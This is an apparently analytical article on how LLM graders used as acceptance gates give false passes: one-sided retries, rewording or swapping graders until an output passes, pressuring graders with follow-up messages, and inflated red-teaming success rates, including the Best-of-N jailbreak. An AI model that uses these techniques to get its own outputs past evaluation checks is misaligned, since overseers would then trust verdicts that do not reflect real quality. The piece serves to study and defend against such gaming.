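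A rule that retries only after a rejection never corrects a false acceptance. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models attempted 72 tasks, and a set of public checks determined whether each answer was accepted or the model tried again. The checks accepted 54 of the first model's initial answers, but 17 of those failed stricter final tests run later. For the second model, 9 of the 49 accepted initial answers failed. The system had kept all 26 without a retry. Every answer that the checks rejected, including those from retries, also failed the final tests, so the checks' only mistakes in this sample were false acceptances.

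An operator can accidentally create a one-sided rule when handling errors. Requests to a grader sometimes fail, and software often repeats them. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), for example, retried every request that failed or returned an unreadable reply. Such retries are fair to both good and bad outputs only if the failures are unrelated to the verdict.

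Unreadable replies can be systematic. *AMEL* (2026) examined 84,088 replies to yes-or-no questions and could not extract an answer from 7.09% of them. This rate varied with the experimental condition and reached 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, which often gave long, conditional replies such as "This depends on". In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge refused to grade a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another refused none. Software that treats a refusal as a formatting error may keep resending the query until it gets a verdict.

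Suppose a grader writes "pass" in 10% of its replies about a bad output and "fail" in the other 90%. The "fail" replies include long lists of faults, so a third of them exceed the length limit and become unreadable. The software receives 10% passes, 60% readable rejections and 30% unreadable replies. If it asks again until it can read a verdict, the bad output's chance of acceptance rises from 10% to 14%, even though the software never asks again after a readable rejection.

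Recording unreadable replies as fails can make this much worse. It seems the cautious choice for a parser, but if another part of the software retries every fail to recover from formatting errors, it also retries the real rejections. The two behaviours together form an any-pass rule, and with three attempts the same bad output now has a 27% chance of acceptance.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses a more neutral rule. Its software repeats a request at most once, with the same input, after a network error, a timeout or a server fault. It never repeats a request because the reply was unreadable, a refusal or cut short. Such replies get a default score and stay in the results. The rule may still favour passes, since a long rejection may be more likely to time out than a short pass, but allowing only one repeat limits the effect.

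## Rewording the instructions or changing the grader

Asking the grader again doesn't change an output's pass rate, so it can't help an output that the grader always rejects. Rewording the instructions changes the pass rate, so it can make the grader consistently accept an output that it consistently rejected before.

In the earlier example of a one-token verdict at temperature 1, an output passes about 2% of the time if the number for "fail" is 4 higher than the number for "pass". Suppose the operator softens one sentence of the instructions, and this raises the number for "pass" by 6. The number for "pass" is then 2 higher, and the same output passes 88% of the time. At temperature 0, the same edit would change the verdict from a nearly certain fail to a nearly certain pass.

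If the operator tries each of *m* configurations once, with pass rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₘ). At temperature 0, most of these pass rates are close to 0 or 1, so the search succeeds if any configuration reliably passes the output.

A pass found this way is also harder to expose. Someone who suspects that an output passed by luck can send it to the same grader again, and if its pass rate is 10%, the grader will probably reject it. But if the operator changed the instructions until the output passed, the grader may pass it on every re-run with the final instructions, in which case re-running can't distinguish this verdict from a sound one.

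### What an operator can change

The operator of the support-answer gate could make any of these changes without arousing suspicion.

| Choice | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Wording | Ask whether the answer is "accurate" instead of "factually correct" |
| Rubric detail | Replace "explains how to cancel" with three separate criteria |
| Scale | Ask for a score from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail |
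| Order of options | Put "fail" before "pass" in the instructions |
| Examples | Add two answers that people have already graded |
| Model | Switch to a newer or cheaper grading model |
| Parser | Leave out unreadable replies instead of counting them as fails |

Five wordings, two levels of detail, three scales, two orders, two sets of examples, three models and two parsers can be combined into 720 different graders. Any one of them might look ordinary to a reader who doesn't know about the others.

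Some of these choices affect how often the grader is right. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions. With two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", the model agreed with the reference labels 76% of the time. With five, agreement fell to 57%. Five labels offer more ways to disagree, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. On the longer scale, the model often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct. An operator who uses such a scale and accepts answers marked partially correct may therefore accept some irrelevant ones.

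### Equivalent instructions, different verdicts

An operator can change a grader's verdict by rewording the instructions, even if the criteria stay the same. *JudgeSense* tested 25 models on 880 items, using pairs of instructions that were worded differently but meant to call for the same decision. One pair, for example, consists of "Is this statement factually correct?" and a question about whether the statement is accurate. Each model judged each item twice under each of its two instructions, so the researchers could compare how often its verdicts differed under the same wording and across wordings.

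Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. It gave identical ratings when the researchers repeated the request, but changed a third of them under the other wording. When it judged whether 250 statements were true, it repeated its verdicts 99.8% of the time but changed about 29 of them when the wording changed. An operator would therefore gain almost nothing by repeating the same request to this grader, but with only two wordings could choose the verdict on those 29 or so statements.

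Averaged over the models, rewording reduced agreement on coherence ratings by 18.1 percentage points more than repetition did. The extra loss was 5.7 points for true-or-false verdicts, which are the closest to a gate's pass or fail, 4.5 points when the models chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 points when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Once the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company, the last two losses were not clearly above their 2-point threshold. Some recent models were steadier than average. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, lost 1.6 points on the true-or-false verdicts and 6.2 on coherence.

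The researchers did not have anyone independent check that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, so differences in meaning may explain some of the loss. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) asked people to check this. The reviewers rated pairs of instructions 76 out of 100 on average for asking for the same task. Five models then graded outputs from 12 datasets under an original instruction and four paraphrases, at a temperature close to 0.

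Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated the same instruction five times. Across the five wordings, their headline figure was 0.24, although their breakdown by task averages 0.40. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, but the comparison with humans is rougher because the researchers rescaled the human figures.

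Their results for yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret because two of the figures are difficult to reconcile. The original instruction gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, which suggests that a pass/fail gate would be fairly safe from rewording. But the rate of identical answers across wordings was only 32%.

No wording was consistently the best. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the original instruction's correlation with those ratings was within 0.02 of the best paraphrase's. This makes it harder to defend a wording chosen after the fact by claiming that it is more accurate than the others. An operator who tries several wordings to get a desired verdict may also succeed without any visible loss of agreement with human raters.

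The effect of a paraphrase is also hard to predict. Pairs of instructions with more similar meanings did not produce more consistent verdicts, so an operator who wants to reverse a verdict has to try several wordings. In one test of factual answers, rewording the instructions changed which of four models ranked first. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen 3.6 Plus anywhere from first to fourth. In a test of dialogue, however, the ranking never changed.

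In a smaller test, Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judge ten of the earlier questions 20 times under each of two equivalent templates. Changing the template changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs (25%), two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

Taking the majority of 20 trials removes much of the run-to-run variation, so these changes are stronger evidence than single flips, though a nearly even split could still reverse by chance. The sample of 20 cases is too small to estimate the rate precisely. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 47%. One template also added step-by-step instructions, so the test did not isolate the effect of wording.

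Changing the model had a similar effect. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave different majority verdicts on seven of the 29 questions (24%) in Yagubyan's main experiment. On three of those seven, GPT-4.1-mini returned a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

### Searching for a wanted conclusion

These tests show how often one change of wording or model alters a verdict. *Large Language Model Hacking* examined the effect of searching through many configurations. It replicated 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a tweet supports a policy or whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. It used 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, all at temperature 0, and collected 13 million labels.

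They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The researchers ran each test once with reference labels, mostly from people, and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the reference labels did not, failed to show one that the reference labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

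The researchers define two quantities, risk and feasibility. Let *L*(φ) be 1 if configuration φ leads to a wrong conclusion and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average of *L*(φ) over all reasonable configurations, which is the probability that one chosen at random leads to a wrong conclusion. This is the relevant figure for a researcher who picks one reasonable configuration and keeps it. Feasibility matters when a researcher tries all of them to get a particular wrong conclusion. That conclusion is feasible if at least one configuration produces it, and the feasibility rate is the share of hypotheses for which this is true.

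The risk ranged from about 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The feasibility rates were much higher.

| Wanted wrong conclusion | Hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives it |
|---|---|
| A significant difference where there is none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where there is one | 98.1% |
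| A significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.3% |

At least one configuration also gave the right conclusion for 99.2% of the hypotheses without a real difference and 96.2% of those with one. A reader who knows only that some reasonable configuration supports a claim therefore knows very little about whether it is true.

Part of the 94.4% comes from including weak models in the search. When the researchers allowed only the seven best models, a search could still find a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real difference. A single configuration of these models gave a false positive about 27% of the time on average, so searching more than doubled the chance of one. If the configurations' mistakes were independent, a search through 35 or more of them would find a false positive almost every time, so they must often be wrong about the same hypotheses.

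The strongest models in the experiment were of the GPT-4o generation, so current models may have lower rates. The researchers also treated the reference labels as correct, so some conclusions they counted as wrong may be right. This is a bigger problem for the risk figures than for feasibility, because someone who can obtain opposite conclusions from the same texts can choose between them, whichever is true.

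### Why prompts can matter little on average

In the same experiment, the choice of prompt explained almost none of the variation in risk. The researchers fitted a regression to predict which combinations of hypothesis, model and prompt would give a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt included worked examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and whether it was detailed or brief accounted for 0.01%. These figures measure how well the prompt's features predict a wrong conclusion, so they don't contradict the success of the search.

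Suppose a researcher tries five wordings on five hypotheses, none of which involves a real difference. Each wording gives one false positive, each on a different hypothesis. Every wording then has an error rate of 20%, so the choice of wording explains none of the variation in risk. But a researcher who tries all five wordings on each hypothesis will find a false positive for every hypothesis.

The regression could not detect this pattern because it included only broad features of each prompt, not the effect of a particular paraphrase on a particular hypothesis. It explained 15.4% of the variance, and such effects would be in the remaining 84.6%. It also controlled for how accurately each configuration labelled the texts, which may hide part of the benefit of a better prompt. And the search could change the model as well as the prompt.

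An operator can't make a gate safe by choosing a generally good prompt, because someone else may find a reasonable alternative that gives the opposite result in a particular case. A small average effect from rewording also doesn't show that trying many prompts is harmless.

The experiment measured statistical significance, which depends on hundreds or thousands of labels, whereas a gate usually gives a verdict on one output, so the 94.4% doesn't estimate how often rewording gets a bad output accepted. A few changed labels can make a result statistically significant, but a plainly bad answer may fail under every sensible wording. The experiment is most like a gate that depends on a total, such as the safety check described earlier that required 95% of responses to pass, where a few changed verdicts are enough if the total is just short of the threshold.

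Two of the findings probably do apply to single verdicts. A low average error rate doesn't limit what a search can find, and results near a threshold are the easiest to change. When the reference labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. For a gate, the equivalent of such a p-value is a borderline output, although rewording can also get outputs accepted that the original grader consistently rejected.

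### Questioning the grader after its verdict

Some gates might let an author reply to the grader and ask it to think again. The reply can have the same effect as rewording the instructions, because it changes the text the grader reads even though the original instructions and the output stay the same.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested follow-up messages on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. Each model compared two answers to each of 100 prompts, which gave 200 first verdicts. Repeating the original request changed two verdicts, and a neutral follow-up changed none. Follow-ups that favoured the rejected answer changed 49% of verdicts, and appeals to authority, the most effective kind, changed 74%. Testing these graders only by repeating the request would therefore have made them seem almost perfectly reliable.

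Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them. The models reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones, but 68% of their initial verdicts were right, so they reversed more right verdicts than wrong ones.

In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to favour without regard to the model's first verdict. The models then changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but on balance they did not move towards the favoured answer. This suggests that the follow-ups made the verdicts unstable more than they steered them. Instability alone could get a rejected output through a gate, because any reversal of a rejection is an acceptance. However, the experiment compared pairs of answers, so the rates for pass/fail verdicts may differ.

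Dutta and Moharir also sent three successive follow-ups about each of 59 verdicts. After the first, 10.2% of the verdicts differed from the originals. The share rose to 39.0% after the second and fell to 18.6% after the third. In total, 27 of the 59 verdicts (46%) changed at some point. Someone who must accept the final verdict could therefore benefit from a reversal in at most 18.6% of cases, while someone who may stop at the first favourable verdict could benefit in up to 46%.

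An operator can't identify the vulnerable verdicts from the grader's stated confidence. The models rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100 in every case, including those where they later reversed their verdicts. Disagreement between the two models was a better warning sign. They reversed 75% of their verdicts on the 17 pairs of answers where they had disagreed at first, compared with 43% on the other 83 pairs.

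### Repairing a rubric or shopping for a verdict

Operators often have good reasons to reword their instructions. Suppose the company in the earlier example moves its cancellation button from the account settings to the billing page. The old rubric would then reject every correct answer, so the operator should change it. The operator may well discover the problem when a good answer fails, so a change that follows a rejection isn't necessarily dishonest.

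The current version of *JudgeSense* replaces one that the researchers withdrew after reviewers examined it. One of the earlier version's instructions had reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every model look less consistent than it was. The correct option also always came first in the paired comparisons, so a model that chose the first option every time would have got a perfect score. The researchers rebuilt the benchmark, described these faults and others they found while rebuilding it, and retracted a claim based on the old version.

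The researchers can explain these faults without mentioning which model they wanted to do well. The same is true of the cancellation button, because its location is a fact about the company's website. But an operator who can say only that the rubric "was too harsh on this answer" has not yet identified a fault. They would need to show which criterion is wrong and why it would also be wrong for other answers.

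The operator should apply a repaired rubric to every output that the faulty one affected. If the repair corrects the location of the button, answers that passed because they gave the old location should now fail. Someone who only wants the rejected output to pass has no reason to look at those answers. Re-judging everything takes a lot of compute, but the operator can at least re-judge a random sample of earlier acceptances along with the disputed rejection.

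Another difference is that repair stops when the grader agrees well enough with human labels, while shopping stops when the output passes. Immediately looking for another change when the first doesn't produce a pass is a sign of shopping, even if each change seems sensible on its own.

A simple paraphrase of the instructions is especially hard to defend as a repair because it doesn't correct any criterion. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts under equivalent wordings agreed with human judgments about equally well. If an output fails under one wording and passes under another, there is no more reason to trust the second verdict than the first. The operator has learned that the verdict depends on the wording and should look for other evidence of the output's quality.

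Fixing real mistakes in a rubric can make a gate too lenient if the operator looks for them only after an unwelcome rejection. The operator will find criteria that are too strict but rarely those that are too loose, because nobody complains about a generous pass. Each correction may be justified, but together they raise the false acceptance rate. A one-sided retry rule has the same bias, and the remedy is to check acceptances for mistakes too.

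The same distinction applies when a grader changes its verdict after a reply. Dutta and Moharir would still allow reversals, since the author may have pointed out a real mistake, but they suggest requiring the grader to identify a substantive error in its first judgement before it may change the verdict. They did not test this, and a grader that reverses under pressure might also report an error that doesn't exist. In their experiment, the models usually justified a reversal with a new explanation that had little in common with the first.

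Outsiders can rarely tell from the final configuration whether the operator was fixing the rubric or rewording it until the grader gave the desired verdict, because a prompt looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the fortieth. *Large Language Model Hacking* similarly concludes that legitimate and manipulated research analyses are almost impossible to tell apart afterwards, so it recommends that researchers preregister their configurations and report every one they tested.

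## What gets accepted after many attempts

Repeated attempts can raise the share of bad outputs among those accepted, but resubmitting the same output has a very different effect from submitting a new one.

### The same outputs submitted again

Suppose authors submit 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are bad, to a grader that passes each good output 90% of the time and each bad one 10% of the time. After one attempt each, the grader accepts 630 good outputs and 30 bad ones, so 4.5% of the accepted outputs are bad.

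The rejected outputs, 70 good and 270 bad, are then resubmitted. This time 63 good and 27 bad outputs pass, so 30% of the new acceptances are bad, the same share as in the original 1,000. Only 7 good outputs remain for the third attempt, along with 243 bad ones, and 79% of the new acceptances are bad. After that, almost no good outputs are left to accept. The bad share of all accepted outputs reaches about 15% after five attempts and 27% after twenty, approaching the 30% it would be with no gate.

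The odds that a particular output is bad change in the same way, starting at 3 to 7. Each rejection multiplies the odds by nine, because a bad output is nine times as likely as a good one to fail, and each pass divides them by nine. One rejection and one pass therefore cancel out. An output that passes on its third attempt, after two rejections, has odds of 27 to 7, so it is more likely to be bad than it was before grading. Someone who sees only the final pass would put the odds at 3 to 63.

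Re-asking can make a gate worse than having no gate. If submitters with good outputs give up after one rejection and only those with bad outputs keep trying, the accepted set ends up with 630 good outputs and 300 bad ones, which is 32% bad.

These figures assume that every bad output has the same pass rate, so they are close to a worst case. If only a quarter of the bad outputs are borderline, with a 40% pass rate, and the rest never pass, the gate still accepts 30 bad outputs on the first attempt. Re-asking then more than doubles the bad share, but it levels off at 9.7% once all 75 borderline outputs have passed.

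### A new output for each attempt

Redrawing has a different effect because a new draft replaces each rejected one. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and each draft has a 30% chance of being bad. The grader again accepts 10% of bad drafts and 90% of good ones. Let *b* be the probability that an attempt produces a bad draft that the grader accepts, and *s* the probability that the grader accepts the draft, good or bad. Then *b* = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and *s* = 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66.

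The first acceptance comes on attempt *k* if the first *k* − 1 drafts fail and the next one passes, which has probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹*s*. The probability that this happens and the accepted draft is bad is (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹*b*. Dividing this by the first probability gives *b*/*s*, the probability that a draft first accepted on attempt *k* is bad, whatever the value of *k*.

An output accepted on the tenth attempt is therefore no more likely to be bad than one accepted on the first. In this example the share of accepted outputs that are bad, *b*/*s*, is 0.03/0.66, or 4.5%, however many attempts the gate allows. The number of bad acceptances still rises, from 30 with one attempt to about 45 with unlimited attempts, because the gate eventually accepts an output for all 1,000 tasks.

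*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves this result for retry-until-accept and also covers an agent that builds each step on the last accepted one. Over *n* steps, the probability that at least one accepted step is wrong is 1 − (1 − *b*/*s*)ⁿ. If the error rate per step, *b*/*s*, is 4.5%, the chance of at least one error in 16 steps is 52%, so a gate that looks strict for single outputs may be too lenient for long pieces of work.

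The proof assumes that attempts are independent and that the grader's error rates are the same for every draft. The share also stays constant across a set of tasks only if the tasks are equally hard. The paper's own experiments suggest that equal difficulty is unrealistic. When GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, worked through chains of arithmetic steps, the rate of wrong answers varied so much between steps that a single error rate did not fit the data.

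### Hard tasks stay in the pool

Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks are impossible for the model, so every draft on them is bad. On the other 900, 20% of drafts are bad. The grader still passes 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones.

On the first attempt, the gate accepts 10 drafts for the 100 impossible tasks, all bad. For the other 900 tasks, it accepts 648 good drafts and 18 bad ones, so 28 of the 676 accepted drafts are bad, or 4.1%. With unlimited redraws, the gate eventually accepts a draft for every task. All 100 drafts for the impossible tasks are bad, as are about 24 of the other 900, so about 124 of the 1,000 accepted drafts are bad, or about 12.4%.

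| Attempts allowed | Re-asking | Redrawing, equally hard tasks | Redrawing, 100 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 4.5% | 11.4% |
| Unlimited | 30.0% | 4.5% | 12.4% |

*Bad share of the accepted set.*

The *b*/*s* rule still holds within each group of tasks. Among accepted outputs, 2.7% are bad for the 900 possible tasks and 100% are bad for the impossible ones, regardless of the number of attempts. But the mix of tasks still waiting for an acceptance changes. After five attempts, an average of one possible task and 59 impossible ones remain, so about 88% of the outputs accepted on the sixth attempt are bad.

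With one attempt, the bad share is the average of *b* divided by the average of *s*, or 0.028/0.676. With unlimited attempts, it is the average of *b*/*s* over the tasks, or 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.027. The second share is larger here because the tasks with the lowest acceptance rates also have the worst accepted outputs.

The share of accepted outputs that are bad doesn't always rise with more attempts, though. On some hard tasks, mistakes might look so convincing that the grader usually accepts bad drafts. Most of those would pass on the first attempt, so later attempts could add mostly good outputs. Whether the bad share rises depends on how many hard tasks there are and how often the grader accepts bad drafts on them.

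### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling can't overcome an imperfect gate. In their study, each model wrote at least 200 short programs per task for the HumanEval benchmark and 50 per task for MBPP. The gate was each benchmark's unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the results. To find out which accepted programs worked, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks.

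A model that can redraw without limit eventually gets a program accepted on every task where any of its programs can pass. Its accuracy is then the average of 1 − *b*/*s* over the tasks, and more computing power can't raise it. This ceiling was lower for weaker models, because more of their accepted programs failed the additional tests. For some models it was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single program per task, so they could not match that accuracy with any number of redraws.

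The ceiling is less certain for the weakest models. Cohere's model Command Light wrote 1,000 programs for each HumanEval task, and on many tasks none passed. Its accuracy with unlimited redraws depends on how many of its eventual passes on those tasks would be correct, which the experiment could not measure.

Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers from a list. One accepted program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

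Stroebl and colleagues then worked out how many attempts a developer should allow. They gave one point for a correct program that passed the original tests and subtracted between zero and eight points for a wrong one that passed. If no program passed within the limit, the score was zero. They ignored the cost of computing, so the only reason to stop early was the risk of accepting a wrong program. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

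The example with 100 impossible tasks shows why the best limit is so low. With the same four-point penalty, the second attempt adds about 114 points over the 1,000 tasks and the third adds about 7, but the fourth loses 19 because most of the tasks the model can do already have an accepted output by then. If all tasks were equally hard, every attempt would have the same ratio of good to bad acceptances, so either every attempt would be worth making or none would.

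The best limit on attempts varied between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose much more slowly, so they could use more attempts, especially when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for this difference.

The wrongly accepted programs were also worse in style. The researchers asked the models to follow conventions for naming variables, writing comments, and limiting the length of lines and functions. Programs that passed only the original tests broke these conventions more often than programs that also passed the additional tests. This held for every model and every measure, so whoever maintains the accepted code may find it harder to read as well as wrong.

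The models are now old. Unlike an LLM grader, a unit test almost always gives the same result on unchanged code, so the models could gain only by generating new code. With an LLM grader, an author can generate new drafts and also submit each one several times. The ceiling applies to any gate that sometimes accepts bad outputs, but its height depends on the gate and the model, so the figures for these tests don't carry over to an LLM grader.

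### One retry with two small models

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (October 2026) found the same problem in two newer models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, which are small enough to run on a personal computer. This is the study cited earlier for a gate that never retried its false acceptances. The 72 tasks were 40 from HumanEval+, 16 database queries and 16 command-line scripts. The gate was a set of public checks, with stricter final tests run later.

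After a rejection, each model wrote one fresh answer and, separately, one repair of the rejected answer based on the error message. Across first answers and retries, the checks accepted 69 answers from Ornith, of which 25 (36%) failed the final tests, and 62 from Gemma, of which 11 (18%) failed.

| Model | Accepted first answers that failed | Accepted retries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ornith | 17 of 54 (31%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
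| Gemma | 9 of 49 (18%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |

Ornith's accepted retries were worse than its accepted first answers, as the argument about hard tasks predicts, but Gemma's were not. The samples are too small to show whether the two models really differ. The retries also include both fresh answers and repairs, so the results don't show what share of accepted answers is bad when a model only gives fresh answers.

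With redrawing, the number of tasks with a right final answer still rose from 37 to 43 for Ornith and from 40 to 45 for Gemma, though neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The success rate can rise while the accepted set gets worse, because some tasks that previously ended in rejection now end in a right answer and others in a wrong one.

The study also calculates a ceiling, but with the first answers held fixed. Even if every rejected task were solved on retry, the wrongly accepted first answers would remain, so Ornith could solve at most 55 of the 72 tasks and Gemma at most 63. Better checks could raise these limits, but a better model for the retries could not.

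Weak checks explain some of the errors. For 16 of the 40 HumanEval+ tasks, the public instructions contained no runnable examples, so the gate checked only that the program loaded and contained the required function. Of Ornith's accepted first answers, 9 of 16 were wrong on tasks without runnable examples, compared with 4 of 19 on tasks with them. For Gemma, the figures were 1 of 14 and 2 of 19, so the weaker checks made no clear difference.

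### Right answers with bad reasoning

A gate that checks only part of the work can also accept bad work. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied solutions to competition mathematics problems. The automatic check compared only the final answer with the reference. Human reviewers then read the accepted solutions step by step and marked those with missing steps, false assumptions, wrong calculations or misunderstood concepts.

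As the models generated more solutions per problem, accuracy generally rose under both the automatic check and the human review. But the gap between the two accuracy figures did not close, and flawed solutions remained, even though a separate reward model, trained to score mathematical solutions, was used to select which ones to submit.

The problem was worse under pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any of the *N* solutions has the right final answer. Pass@N gave much higher accuracy under automatic grading than letting the reward model choose one solution, but many of the additional successes had faulty reasoning. The gap was much smaller when people checked the solutions.

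Among solutions with right answers, a larger share were also flawed when the problems were harder. This fits the argument about difficult tasks, since a model that can't solve a problem properly is more likely to reach the right answer by a guess or a lucky error. General models produced more flawed solutions than models trained for mathematics, and even the largest general model, Llama 3.1 70B, did worse than a specialised model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

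Whether such a solution counts as a false acceptance depends on the purpose of the gate. A student who needs only the number may not care about a skipped step, but a teacher grading a proof would. The experiment left out newer models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their rates may differ.

### Scores that fall on a second measurement

A team that re-asks the grader can report a high pass rate that later tests don't reproduce. In the first example, the gate accepts about 964 of the 1,000 outputs within twenty attempts, which the team could report as a 96% pass rate. If someone else grades each accepted output once, only about 68% pass, because 264 of the accepted outputs are bad and the grader passes just a tenth of those.

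A smaller fall is normal even without gaming. About 86% of the outputs that the gate accepts on a single attempt would pass a second time, since the grader also fails a tenth of the good ones. Redrawing on equally hard tasks gives the same 86%. An unusually large fall may therefore be a sign that someone re-asked until the grader accepted the output.

Numerical scores fall in the same way when an output is graded again. In the earlier example, the best of ten scores averages 7.07, but an eleventh would average only 6.3, the output's usual score.

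However, a stable score doesn't prove quality, because a program with a bug that the unit tests miss will pass those tests every time. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would not have seen the gap they found if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to measure accuracy. With repeated attempts, weaker models could score about as well as stronger ones on the original tests, and only the additional tests showed that many of the accepted programs were wrong.

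The second measurement can therefore find mistakes that a gate makes consistently only if it uses a better check, such as a larger set of tests or a human review of a random sample.

### Wrong examples in training data

Developers often build training data by rejection sampling, which means generating many solutions to each problem and keeping those that pass a check. If they keep generating solutions until one passes, they are using the same stopping rule as redrawing, so the finished dataset is an accepted set with the same kinds of errors.

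These errors are concentrated in the hardest problems. In the example with 100 impossible tasks, unlimited redraws give a dataset with 124 bad solutions, 100 of them for the impossible tasks. A buyer who checked a random sample would estimate that about 12% of the examples are wrong, which may seem tolerable, but every example for the hardest tenth of the tasks is wrong, and the model may most need good examples of those tasks.

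If the developer stopped after five attempts, the dataset would contain about 41 solutions to impossible tasks instead of 100, and it would lose only about one of the 900 possible tasks.

Two groups expect such examples to harm the models trained on them. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that a weak model and an imperfect check can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on flawed solutions may learn the answers without learning how to reach them. The damage could build up when developers repeat the process, because each new model learns from solutions the previous one wrote.

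Neither group trained a model to test this. A test would require training one model on the accepted solutions and another on the same set with the wrong ones removed or corrected, then comparing the two. A model may tolerate some wrong examples, so if 12% of the training examples are wrong, that doesn't mean the trained model will be wrong 12% more often.

Cleaning the data with another model may also be hard. Wang and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4o, to find solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, and none did well compared with the human reviewers. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check them against human labels before relying on them.

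### Grader errors reported as successful attacks

In red-teaming, researchers try to get a model to produce harmful content, for example by disguising a forbidden request. An LLM grader then judges whether the response is harmful, and a "harmful" verdict counts as a successful attack. A false acceptance here is a harmless response that the grader judges harmful, which makes the attack look stronger and the model less safe.

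Some attacks depend on large numbers of attempts. Best-of-N, for example, randomly changes the characters in a request, collects many responses and picks the one that a grader rates most likely to be harmful. In one set of experiments, it made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose the model never produces anything harmful, but the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. If these errors were independent, the attack would appear to succeed on 63% of requests with 1,000 attempts each, and on almost all of them with 10,000.

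Those experiments come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared the verdicts of several LLM graders with more than 6,000 human labels. The responses came from four open models under five kinds of attack. The graders were much less reliable on these responses than earlier tests had suggested, and grader errors accounted for part of the reported success of many of the attacks. Best-of-N benefited from these errors more than most. None of the attacks was designed to exploit the grader, so researchers can get inflated results without intending to.

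The human reviewers labelled only responses that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. This was a sensible use of their time, because most attacks end in an obvious refusal. But it removed most of the easy cases, which probably makes the graders look worse than they would on all responses. The labels also can't be used to estimate how many harmful responses that grader missed.

To correct a reported success rate, the paper recommends multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. If an attack appears to succeed on 60% of requests and people confirm half of the grader's "harmful" verdicts, the corrected rate is 30%. The precision has to come from a similar search. As attempts accumulate, the requests still without a "harmful" verdict may increasingly be ones that the model always handles safely, so later "harmful" verdicts are more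 likely to be errors. A precision measured on single attempts could then be too high for an attack that makes thousands.

Developers can make the opposite mistake when they test their own models. Suppose a model gives 90 safe responses and 10 harmful ones, the grader is right 90% of the time, and the model needs a 95% safety pass rate for release. One round of grading gives a pass rate of only 82%, because the grader wrongly flags nine of the safe responses. The developer reasonably suspects false alarms and regrades each flagged response, up to ten attempts in all. All the safe responses then pass, but so do six or seven of the harmful ones. The reported rate rises to about 96.5%, and the model qualifies for release although only 90% of its responses are safe.

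## Frozen prompts and settings

An operator who fixes the whole grader before any output arrives can't later pick the wording that suits a particular output. The freeze has to cover every part that can change a verdict, because an operator who freezes only the prompt can still try different models or parsers until an output passes.

| Part | What to fix | Example for the support-answer gate |
|---|---|---|
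| Prompt | The full text, the order of options and the number of outputs per request | One answer per request, "pass" before "fail" |
| Rubric | Every criterion and its weight | Settings page, button and confirmation step, all required |
| Examples | Every graded example, in order | One pass, then one fail |
| Model | Provider, platform and exact version | A dated version, not "latest" |
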